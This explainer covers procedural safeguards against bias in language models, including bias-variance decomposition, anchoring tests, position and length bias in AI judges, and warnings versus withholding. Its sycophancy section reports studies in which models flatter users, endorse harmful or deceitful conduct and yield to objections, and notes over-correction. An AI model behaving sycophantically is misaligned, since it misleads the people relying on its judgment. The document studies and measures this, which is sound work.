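# Procedural methods for reducing bias in AI reasoning

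## What is bias in an AI's reasoning, and what is a procedural safeguard?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models make random errors as well as biased ones, which lean in the same direction each time. Procedural methods aim to reduce the biased errors without changing the model. They are rules for how a model reaches an answer or how someone checks it, for example by hiding a number that might sway the model, having a second model check the answer, taking a vote among several answers, or having two models argue in front of a judge. Most of these rules resemble older practices in human institutions, such as blinding in medical trials, peer review of scientific papers and adversarial hearings in court.

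The models in question are language models, programs that take a text as input and compute the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. A model writes by drawing one piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Because the draw is random, asking the same question twice may produce different answers. Each run is called a *sample*. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

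### Bias and noise

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, and two models each estimate it five times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 118, 122, 120, 116, 124 | 80, 120, 100, 90, 110 |
| Average answer | 120 | 100 |
| Bias | 20 | 0 |
| Variance | 8 | 200 |
| Mean squared error | 408 | 200 |

Bias is the distance from the truth to the average answer. Variance measures noise: it is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Together they make up the whole of the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors:

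mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each answer's error is its difference from the average answer plus the average answer's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over all the answers eliminates the cross term, because differences from an average sum to zero. Model A's mean squared error is therefore 400 from bias plus 8 from noise, while Model B's 200 comes entirely from noise.

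Averaging the five answers gives 100 for Model B, which is exactly right, and 120 for Model A, which is still wrong by 20. Model B's exact result is partly luck, since the errors in five scattered answers seldom cancel completely. Averaging k independent answers divides the variance by k and leaves the bias unchanged. Going from one answer to five therefore reduces Model B's expected squared error from 200 to 40, but Model A's only from 408 to 401.6. A hundred answers would reduce Model B's to 2, but Model A's can't fall below 400 however many answers are averaged.

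Model A's consistency is misleading. Its answers lie within 8 of one another, while Model B's range over 40, so someone who did not know the truth would probably trust Model A. We can measure noise from the spread of the answers alone, but we need to know the right answer to detect bias. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that an organisation can measure noise by giving the same case to several interchangeable employees and comparing their answers, even if nobody knows the right one. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the figure was closer to 55 percent. This exercise would not have shown whether the premiums were too high overall.

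Because bias is predictable, people can write a rule in advance to target it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, picture a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land off target in the same area, so anyone would bet on the next shot landing there too.

The decomposition applies to language models with one change. Statisticians usually consider how a model's predictions would vary if it were retrained many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead held each model fixed and, in most of their tests, sampled it at least 30 times on every question. On a multiple-choice question, bias is then a tendency to pick the same wrong option, and variance is a tendency to pick different options from one sample to the next. To test averaging, they drew 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions,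 and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change, as the theory predicts.

They also measured what share of each model's error came from variance. (This share is 2% for Model A above and 100% for Model B.) The share rose as models reasoned for longer. On easy questions, it fell as models in the Qwen3 family got larger, so bias made up more of the little error that remained. The models date from 2025 and the size comparison rests mainly on one family, but the pattern suggests that averaging helps least when a model is already good.

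When the answer is a choice and people take a majority vote instead of averaging, the vote can amplify bias. If a model picks the right one of two options 30% of the time, the majority of eleven independent samples is right only about 8% of the time.

Whether an error counts as bias depends on what one averages over. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a theoretical treatment of panels of fallible judges, splits each judge's lasting lean into a part common to all judges, a part common to those on the same panel, and a part specific to that judge. Asking the same judge again removes none of this lean, and averaging over a panel shrinks only the part specific to each judge. So if one language model overestimates house prices and other models do not, its lean is bias for a user who resamples that model, but close to noise for a user who polls twenty different models. Kahneman and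 his co-authors, who study organisations of people, classify the judge-specific part as noise.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The statistical meaning is the one just given. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) contrasts it with the meaning most people have in mind when they call a language model biased, namely skews that harm particular social groups. That social meaning is the commonest one in machine learning too, according to the survey *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), and it covers a good deal: *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists derogatory language, stereotypes, hate speech and the treatment of a dominant group as the norm. (Engineers also use "bias" for a constant that a layer of a neural network adds to its output, as *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) notes. That use has nothing to do with error.)

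The third meaning comes from psychology, where a cognitive bias is a named pattern of systematic error in judgment. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three mental shortcuts that usually work well but lead to "systematic and predictable errors". One is adjustment from an anchor, in which people asked for a number start from whatever number is at hand and end up too close to it. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) defines a bias as a deviation from an objective standard, which can be logic as well as fact. For example, someone might prefer $25 in 51 weeks to $20 in 50 weeks, but $20 today to $25 next week. Those preferences are inconsistent, even though they involve no mistake about the world.

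A cognitive bias doesn't always produce a statistical bias. If the prompt contains the same misleading number every time, anchoring shifts every answer in the same direction, and averaging the answers doesn't remove the error. If the number changes randomly between attempts, the shifts partly cancel in the average, and anchoring appears as noise.

*Stars, Stripes, and Silicon* (2024) argues that language models cannot have cognitive biases because they lack cognition, and that what looks like cognitive bias is bias in the language of the training data, which the model reproduces. Designers of a safeguard can leave most of this dispute open. Kahneman separated bias as an average error from bias as a psychological mechanism, and an experimenter can measure the average error, and test whether a rule reduces it, without knowing the mechanism. But the argument also implies, though its proponents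 do not say so, that models trained on much the same text will tend to have the same biases, which makes a second model a weaker check on the first.

Procedural safeguards for reasoning aim to reduce systematic error in the statistical and cognitive senses. Social bias is relevant where researchers have tested a procedure on it, for instance by removing a person's gender or race from a case before the model sees it.

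### What makes a safeguard procedural

A procedural safeguard is a fixed rule about how an answer is produced or checked. The alternative is to retrain the model, which means using new examples or rewards to change its parameters, the very large set of numbers that hold what it has learned. Only someone who controls the parameters can do that. A hospital or newspaper that rents access to a model usually cannot, but it can decide what goes into the prompt, how many answers to collect and who reviews them. The drawback is that a procedure adds work to every question, whereas a successful retraining is done once.

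The line between procedure and training is slightly blurred. Instructing a model to reason step by step is a procedure, but training it to do so by habit is not. Many providers let the user set how much reasoning a model may do before answering, and choosing that setting is a procedure that relies on a trained ability. A developer may also train a verifier, which is a model or program that accepts or rejects proposed answers. This safeguard still counts as procedural as long as the model being checked stays the same.

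Psychologists have long drawn a similar contrast. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the first to study how to correct biases, distinguished faults in the person from faults in the task. Soll and colleagues turn this into two strategies, "modify the decision maker" and "modify the environment". Education modifies the decision maker, and retraining is the counterpart for a model. But Soll and colleagues also count thinking strategies such as "think of the opposite" as modifying the decision maker, because a person can learn one and keep using it. Putting the same advice in a language model's prompt doesn't change its parameters, so for a model the advice is part of the environment.

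They also distinguish two kinds of change to the environment, and the distinction applies to models almost unchanged. Some changes prompt better thinking, as when an employer shows staff a graph of how savings grow. Others leave the bias in place and work around it. In Save More Tomorrow, an American retirement scheme, employees commit to saving out of future raises, so their current spending never falls and their dislike of losses isn't triggered. Asking a model for reasons against its first answer is meant to prompt better thinking. Deleting the anchor from the prompt works around the bias, since the model is still just as prone to anchoring but has nothing to anchor on.

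### Where the idea comes from

Attempts to correct human biases began soon after psychologists had catalogued them. Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, reviewed attempts to reduce hindsight bias (the sense after an event that one knew it all along) and overconfidence. *Debiasing* compares these attempts to destructive testing in engineering, where engineers load a design until it breaks to learn where it can be trusted. Debiasing attempts similarly test how well a bias withstands efforts to reduce it, and judgment improves if the bias weakens.

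One suspected cause of overconfidence was that people look for support for the answer they have already picked. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, therefore had participants write reasons for and against both possible answers before choosing one and stating how likely it was to be right. Soll and colleagues, 35 years later, still recommend spelling out why a first answer might be wrong as a remedy for excessive optimism.

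*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared prompting people to consider the opposite possibility with telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment examined how people absorb new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test a hunch about someone's personality. The prompt came either from explicit instructions or from materials that made the opposite possibility conspicuous. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair. A plausible explanation is that "consider the opposite" tells people what to do, while "be unbiased" only gives them a goal.

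The phrase "procedural debiasing" goes back at least to Lopes's *Procedural debiasing* (1987), where the procedures were mental. Lopes broke judgment into stages, from scanning the information to adjusting a running overall estimate, and corrected the stage that went wrong. One experiment trained people out of a common adjustment error, and another directed their attention so that they weighted the evidence better.

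Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein shifted the procedure from the individual's mind to the organisation. Their book *Noise* (2021) recommends decision hygiene, meaning steps that improve judgment without targeting any particular bias, much as handwashing works against germs nobody has identified. As an example, Kahneman told Nesterak that the options in a decision can be treated like job candidates. The decision maker breaks the decision into separate aspects, judges each on the facts without letting one judgment influence another, and forms an overall impression only at the end.

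Decision hygiene mainly reduces noise, so applying it to AI requires care. Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, which means a procedure can make a model considerably more accurate by reducing variance alone. Improved accuracy therefore does not, by itself, show that the model's bias has shrunk.

### The procedures, and the question of independence

Six families of procedure account for most of the work on language models:

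- Warnings and structured prompts alert the model to a bias or give it steps to follow.
- Withholding keeps the biasing information out of the model's input.
- Verification passes a proposed answer to a verifier.
- Ensembles combine several samples, or several models, by vote or average.
- In discussion among models, each model reads the others' answers and revises its own.
- In judged debate, models argue about an answer before a human or AI judge, who decides.

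Every safeguard except withholding relies on later reasoning to correct errors in earlier reasoning. Whether this can work depends on how independent the checker's errors are from the original ones. Suppose a model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, and a checker also errs on 10 in 100. If their errors are independent, they overlap on about one question, and the checker catches about nine of the ten mistakes. If the checker errs on the same ten questions, it catches none, and everyone involved becomes more confident in the wrong answers.

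Arbuzov quantifies the same problem for panels using a mathematical model of judges. In this model, twelve judges whose leanings correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their noise drops to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's scores are therefore much steadier than one judge's but nearly as biased. How strongly real language models' errors correlate has to be measured, but Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

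People face a mild version of this when they check themselves. Soll and colleagues report that averaging two guesses by the same person typically yields about half the gain of averaging guesses by two different people. They also report that people are poor at seeing their own biases but often good at seeing the same biases in others, which is one argument for having someone else check.

Errors that point in opposite directions are even better than independent errors, and a procedure can sometimes produce them. For example, a language model that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. If a designer asks it twice, with the order swapped the second time, the preference helps each answer once and cancels in the average. Arbuzov's model also explains why swapping does not remove a preference for long answers, which favours the same answer in either order.

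## How are biases, and the effect of a safeguard on them, measured?

Experimenters can detect a bias even when they don't know the right answer to a question. They write two versions of the question that differ only in something that should not matter, such as a random number mentioned in passing or the order of the options. An unbiased model would answer both versions alike, so if a model's answers consistently differ, at least one of them must be wrong. Experimenters ask each version several times, or write many such pairs, so that they don't mistake noise for bias.

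This test misses errors common to both versions, so a model that overestimates every house price by 20% would pass. The test also fails if the difference between the versions is relevant to the answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) presented the same number to models either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Moving an estimate toward the number is a mistake in the first case but often sensible in the second.

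### The anchoring index

In a test of anchoring, one version of the question mentions a high number and the other a low one. Jacowitz and Kahneman devised the usual measure in 1995 for experiments on people, and *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) applies it to language models. It divides the gap between the median answers by the gap between the anchors. Jhang uses a version with logarithms:

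anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect, and 1 if the estimates differ by the same ratio as the anchors. Suppose a bridge is 600 metres long. Jhang's rule is to multiply and divide the truth by 1.5, which gives anchors of 900 and 400 metres. If a model estimates 660 metres after the high anchor and 550 after the low one, then

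anchoring index = ln(660/550) / ln(900/400) = 0.182 / 0.811 ≈ 0.22

Distance on a logarithmic scale depends on ratio, so both anchors are equally far from the truth, although one is 300 metres too high and the other 200 metres too low.

The index measures only how far the anchor moves the answer, so a model that answered 1,320 and 1,100 metres would have the same index, despite being wrong by a factor of about two.

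Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95 in Jhang's tests, meaning its estimates followed the anchors almost all the way, even though the prompt described them as random. OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low scores. Some low scores may reflect recall of the answers more than resistance to anchoring. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped anchoring from their main tests. If a model can recall the length of the bridge, its low index is weak evidence about how it would estimate something unfamiliar.

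### Does more reasoning reduce cognitive biases?

A popular theory in psychology is that biases such as anchoring come from fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can override. If the same is true of language models, longer reasoning should make them less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this prediction on seven models from four families, pairing models that reason before answering with similar ones that don't.

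The test used 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in a control version and a version with a manipulation such as an anchor, and the model chose from a scale of 7 or 11 numbered options. Kraishan collected ten answers per version in each setting, 12,350 in all, and computed

bias score = direction × (average option with manipulation − average option without) / (number of options − 1)

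The direction is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model shifted the way people do. If an anchor that raises people's choices also raises the model's average choice on an 11-point scale from 5.0 to 6.6, the score is 0.16, the average Kraishan found for anchoring.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay too close to a number seen first | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
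| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing plan they have invested in | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability | Judge events likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |

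All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans, but leaned in the opposite direction on framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation. After Kraishan corrected for testing six biases at once, only the anchoring and framing effects differed reliably from zero.

A negative score is still a bias, because the answer still depends on something that supposedly doesn't matter. Training against familiar human biases may have overcorrected the models. For loss aversion, Kraishan suggests that the models may be choosing the option with the highest expected value. But if the two versions contained the same relevant information, a model that maximised expected value would answer both alike. Either the models are doing something else, or some of the loss-aversion pairs differ in a way that matters. It is hard to tell which, because there are only five pairs and the size of the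 effect varies widely among them.

The results also conflict with those of Malberg and colleagues, who reported human-like biases across 20 models. Kraishan took the questions from their benchmark but used fewer of them, newer models and repeated samples, and cannot say which of these differences explains the disagreement.

The size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as reasoning increased. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and recorded how many each model used. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned more as the limit rose, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest setting. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79% and 52% of calls. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the tokens used rather than with the limits. Reasoning models' bias was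 0.03 larger in absolute size than their counterparts', with an interval from −0.01 to +0.07, so there may be no difference.

This is reasonable evidence that a few hundred or a couple of thousand tokens of reasoning don't remove these biases. It is much weaker evidence about longer reasoning, because no setting averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any question and the models date from 2025.

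### Position and length bias in AI judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. To test such a judge for position bias, experimenters show it the same two answers in both orders. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the winner. *Position bias* is how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first differs from 50%. The two measures can differ. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20 of 100 pairs, whichever comes second on another 20, and the same answer in both orders on the rest, its flip rate is 40% but its position bias is zero.

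Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of answers to general questions, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Qwen3-8B was also the most repeatable of the judges that took both tests, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself when asked again. Choosing a judge by repeatability alone would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst judges. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that have it, so those judges might do better or worse in ordinary use.

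Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it failed to choose the same summary in both orders on 908 pairs. It picked the second position both times on 794 of those pairs, and the first position both times on only one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order flipped between 24% (gpt-oss-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of verdicts. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of only 9% on MT-Bench. Summaries of the same text may be harder to tell apart than MT-Bench answers, which would increase the effect of position on the verdict.

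Length bias, or verbosity bias, is harder to isolate, because longer answers are sometimes better. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. But length varies along with everything else in a set of ordinary answers, so a near-zero correlation doesn't rule out length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead padded some answers with filler and cut others short. A judge that assesses only quality should reject the padding and prefer the complete answer to the shortened one. Some judges did reward length for its own sake, since three of the five favoured padded answers, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude scored −0.12. These four judges all preferred complete answers to shortened ones at least 88% of the time.

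### Sycophancy

Requests for personal advice rarely have a known right answer, so researchers compare models' responses with people's. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Science*, found that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. This is a relative difference, so if people endorsed 40% of the actions, models would endorse about 60%. People are an imperfect standard because they may be too harsh, but some cases leave less room for doubt. When users' behaviour was harmful, including deceitful or illegal conduct, models endorsed it 47% of the time (Stanford University, 2026).

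When a question has a right answer, the usual test is to have the user object to the model's answer and count how often the model changes it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows that this count is hard to interpret because models sometimes change their answers when asked again without an objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems. Huang and Zhang therefore replayed each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the changes that still occurred.

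The wording of the objection had a large effect. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user asserted the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for assertion and 22 for questioning. Across ten models, rankings based on assertions had almost no correlation with rankings based on questioning. The effects were also almost 40 points larger on cases where the model's own answers were close to evenly split than on cases where it always gave the same answer. A benchmark full of clear-cut cases will therefore make a model look less sycophantic than it is on difficult ones.

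Short tests miss some sycophancy. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user sent five messages, adapting each to the model's replies. Eight recent models gave way or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of conversations, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply.

### How much of the error is noise?

Paired tests find only the biases that somebody thought to look for. Hägele and colleagues took a broader approach. On tasks where success is known, they measured the variance share, which is the fraction of a model's total error over all questions that comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions they used a logarithmic penalty instead of squared error. If a sample gives the right answer a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*. Suppose there are two options, and two samples give the right one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average error is (0.223 +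 1.609) / 2 = 0.916. The bias part is the penalty for the average prediction, which is the geometric mean of the samples' probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to one. Here the average prediction is 50–50, so the bias part is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Variance makes up the remaining 0.223, or 24% of the error.

This bias part includes any shortfall from certainty in the model's average prediction, as well as a lean toward a wrong answer. The model in the example favours neither option on average, but it still counts as biased because its average prediction is uncertain. A large bias share may therefore mean that a model is consistently unsure.

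The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Difficulty could explain why the variance share rose with the length of reasoning, since models reason longest on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared different answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning than usual had a clearly higher variance share, although they were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning. A model may also reason for longer because its reasoning has gone wrong, so length itself may not be the cause.

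Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved their accuracy on science questions, and the variance share of their error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If total error and the variance share both fall, variance must have fallen by a larger proportion than bias. This fits Kraishan's finding that extra reasoning left cognitive biases in place, and it suggests that longer reasoning works partly by removing noise.

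In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. The share of error due to variance fell with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest general-knowledge questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy, because variance shrank more slowly than bias. Resampling a large model should therefore help most on hard questions.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging reduced variance but not bias in their ensembling test. They add that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because the model can't undo an action and try again.

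### What a fair test of a safeguard needs

**A compute-matched control.** Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. Drafting, criticising and revising each answer raises this to 76%, but uses three times as much computation. Because several attempts can average out noise, the fair comparison is with three ordinary attempts. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right on a two-option question, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. The procedure therefore does better than a single answer but worse than a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation. Experimenters should match the number of tokens that models actually use, since Kraishan's models often ignored their token limits.

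The control should also match the format of the conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured how a biased message from the user affected a model's own biases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the bias was 0.35 with no message, 0.40 with a biased message and 0.44 with a neutral one. Adding either message increased the bias, and the increase was slightly smaller when the message was biased. A safeguard that adds a warning or another turn could also change a bias score merely by adding text, whatever the text says.

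Bias and accuracy are scored separately. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint toward a wrong answer. The bias score is the number of questions the model gets right without the hint but wrong with it.

| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no hint | 80 | 62 |
| Correct, misleading hint | 60 | 58 |
| Bias score | 20 | 4 |

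The safeguard cuts the bias score by four-fifths, but the model gives fewer correct answers both with and without the hint. The hint reduces its accuracy less mainly because the model has fewer correct answers to lose. Even a model that always picked option C would have a bias score of zero.

In real experiments, too, reducing a bias does not always improve accuracy. Jhang found that asking for probabilities on a smaller scale than 0 to 100 made models repeat numbers from the question less often but increased their errors. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), debiasing prompts greatly reduced the preference for options in certain positions but slightly worsened results on judgment tasks. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) found that the choices that improved accuracy were not the ones that made answers less dependent on position.

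**Counting changes in both directions** separates the answers a safeguard repairs from those it spoils. In the invented example, correct answers under the misleading hint fell from 60 to 58. The safeguard might have spoiled two right answers and changed nothing else, or it might have spoiled 12 and repaired 10. In the second case, it may be worth keeping if someone can find a way to prevent the damage. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares a model's answers when the prompt contains no opinion, a correct opinion or an incorrect one. It reports separately how often right answers become wrong and wrong answers become right.

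Some of these changes happen by chance. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, two independent attempts will go from right to wrong 21% of the time, and from wrong to right another 21%. Experimenters should subtract the rate at which answers change when they simply ask the question again.

Tests for sycophancy should also check for over-correction, because a model can avoid sycophancy by never changing its mind. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested models on suggestions that were right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when the same suggestions came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it was also far less responsive to apparently reliable sources.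 Prompts against sycophancy also made models less responsive to these sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports the same problem after retraining. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted a correction only 27% to 47% of the time when they had answered incorrectly and the user tentatively offered the right answer. Over-correction can also affect tone. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures from 64% to 7%, but failures to respond properly to the user's feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 42%. That increase was smaller when the prompt also asked for proportionate warmth, so designers can use an over-correction test to improve a safeguard as well as to reject it.

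Researchers can measure the same bias in several ways, and the result can depend on which one they choose, so it helps to fix hypotheses in advance. In Kraishan's test, as GPT-5.1 reasoned more, its average score became more negative while the absolute size of its biases grew. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could report either that reasoning made the model less prone to human biases or that it made the model more biased.

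Writing predictions down beforehand also makes it clear when they fail. Norman and colleagues predicted that three judges built to reason would all have position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Jhang published a plan for 45 tests before collecting the main data. For each test, the plan set the smallest effect that would count as important. If there were no real effects, 45 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about two positive results by chance, so Jhang used stricter thresholds. Eleven results met them, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum set in advance, and it was harmful. Asking gpt-oss-120b for several estimates instead of one raised its error by about 10 percentage points on questions whose outcomes were already available to it.

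## Is it enough to warn a model about a bias, or must the biasing information be withheld?

Withholding biasing information has worked better than warning the model about it in most experiments that compare the two. A warning leaves the information in the prompt, so the model still has to correct for it. But withholding requires knowing which information is biasing, and sometimes the model needs that information.

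### Warnings

The simplest warning names the bias. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers, and added warnings such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." They also tested the bandwagon effect, a pull toward whatever the majority prefers. They told the model that most people favoured one answer, then asked again and told it that most people favoured the other. Without a warning, GPT-3.5 sided with the supposed majority both times on 52% of pairs. With a warning, this fell to 26%, and the figure for GPT-4 fell from 21% to 14%.

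GPT-4 chose by position on about 15% of pairs with or without the warning about order. The warning probably didn't help because the effect of position doesn't come from a particular sentence that the model could disregard, as it could the claim about the majority after a warning. The model would have to work out how much position was affecting its choices.

Huang and colleagues tested a more general instruction on 30 judgment biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models to think carefully, use only objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate all the options fairly. Accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points on average, but the effect varied greatly from bias to bias.

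| Bias | What it is | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overestimating one's influence over events | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing | Choosing differently when the same facts have different wording | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Mental accounting | Treating money differently depending on its source or purpose | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
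| Disposition effect | Selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Favouring immediate rewards so strongly that choices become inconsistent over time | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with valid heuristics, or shortcuts that usually give the right answer. For example, preferring money sooner is often sensible, but a model trying hard to be objective might abandon that preference altogether.

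The way they define accuracy allows another explanation. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the one the same model gives to a control version of the question, without the biasing material. The control answer may be wrong, so an instruction that shifted the model's answers in general could lower measured accuracy even if the new answers were better. The table therefore shows that the instruction made some answers less consistent with the control, but not necessarily worse.

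The same study reported that the model's answers to opinion questions became 40.5 points less dependent on the position of the options. The debiasing condition also shuffled the options, however, so the gain may not be due to the warning alone. In a different task, telling the model that the order was random and irrelevant did not reduce its dependence on position.

Warnings also work inconsistently against social bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no debiasing prompt consistently stopped models' existing biases from carrying over into the task. Given one of the prompts, Llama 3 70B rewrote every sentence it was given instead of answering the question.

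### Giving the model something to do

In Lord and colleagues' experiments, people corrected their biases better when they considered the opposite possibility than when they tried to be fair. Several prompts for models similarly replace a goal, such as being fair, with a specific task.

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) applied this to questions about stereotypes. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same stereotype, but a model may reject one and accept the other. In their method, the model answers a question, considers the same question with the opposite wording, writes guidelines for a fair answer, and revises its first answer. They tested eight small models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. The gap in bias between positive and negative wordings shrank by 92% on average, and overall bias by 93%. Ordinary debiasing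 prompts also reduced overall bias but often left the gap. The questions in this test never contain enough information to name anyone, so "Unknown" is always the right answer. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the models becoming more reluctant to choose anyone at all.

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce stereotyping in people, and compared the resulting methods with eleven others. The two methods with the best average ranks were guided revision, in which the model uses the techniques to revise its own answer, and guided revision combined with retraining. A procedure without retraining therefore came close to the best result, at least on social bias.

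Considering several cases together can also help. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), information about how people had behaved in an experiment affected whether ChatGPT accepted a series of gambles. When ChatGPT had to decide on all the gambles at once, the effect remained only where the possible gain and loss were equal. Expected value gives no reason to accept or refuse such a gamble, so a small influence can determine the choice.

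For anchoring, Kraishan asked models to restate the anchor before answering, which makes the biasing number more prominent. Anchoring fell on all five questions, although it rose in one model, DeepSeek-V3. Five questions are too few to settle the matter, because all five would move in the same direction one time in sixteen even if the instruction did nothing.

A checklist can reduce one model's errors and increase another's. Jhang gave models short stories that called for updating a probability given new evidence, along with a three-line checklist to fill in: the starting probability, the shift due to the evidence, and the final estimate. Compared with asking for a single number, the checklist reduced the average error of Nemotron 3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model, from 24 percentage points to 17, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 16 to 25. These tests were exploratory and used only eight stories,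 but they are a reason to test a checklist on the model that will use it.

### Finding and deleting the biasing sentence

A model can also clean up the prompt before answering it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, call their version self-adaptive cognitive debiasing. It has three steps:

1. **Determine.** The model breaks the prompt into sentences and decides whether each may contain a cognitive bias. If none does, it goes straight to answering the question.
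2. **Analyse.** The model says which biases the suspect sentences contain, and why.
3. **Debias.** The model rewrites the prompt so that it would not bias a human reader, while keeping the task the same.

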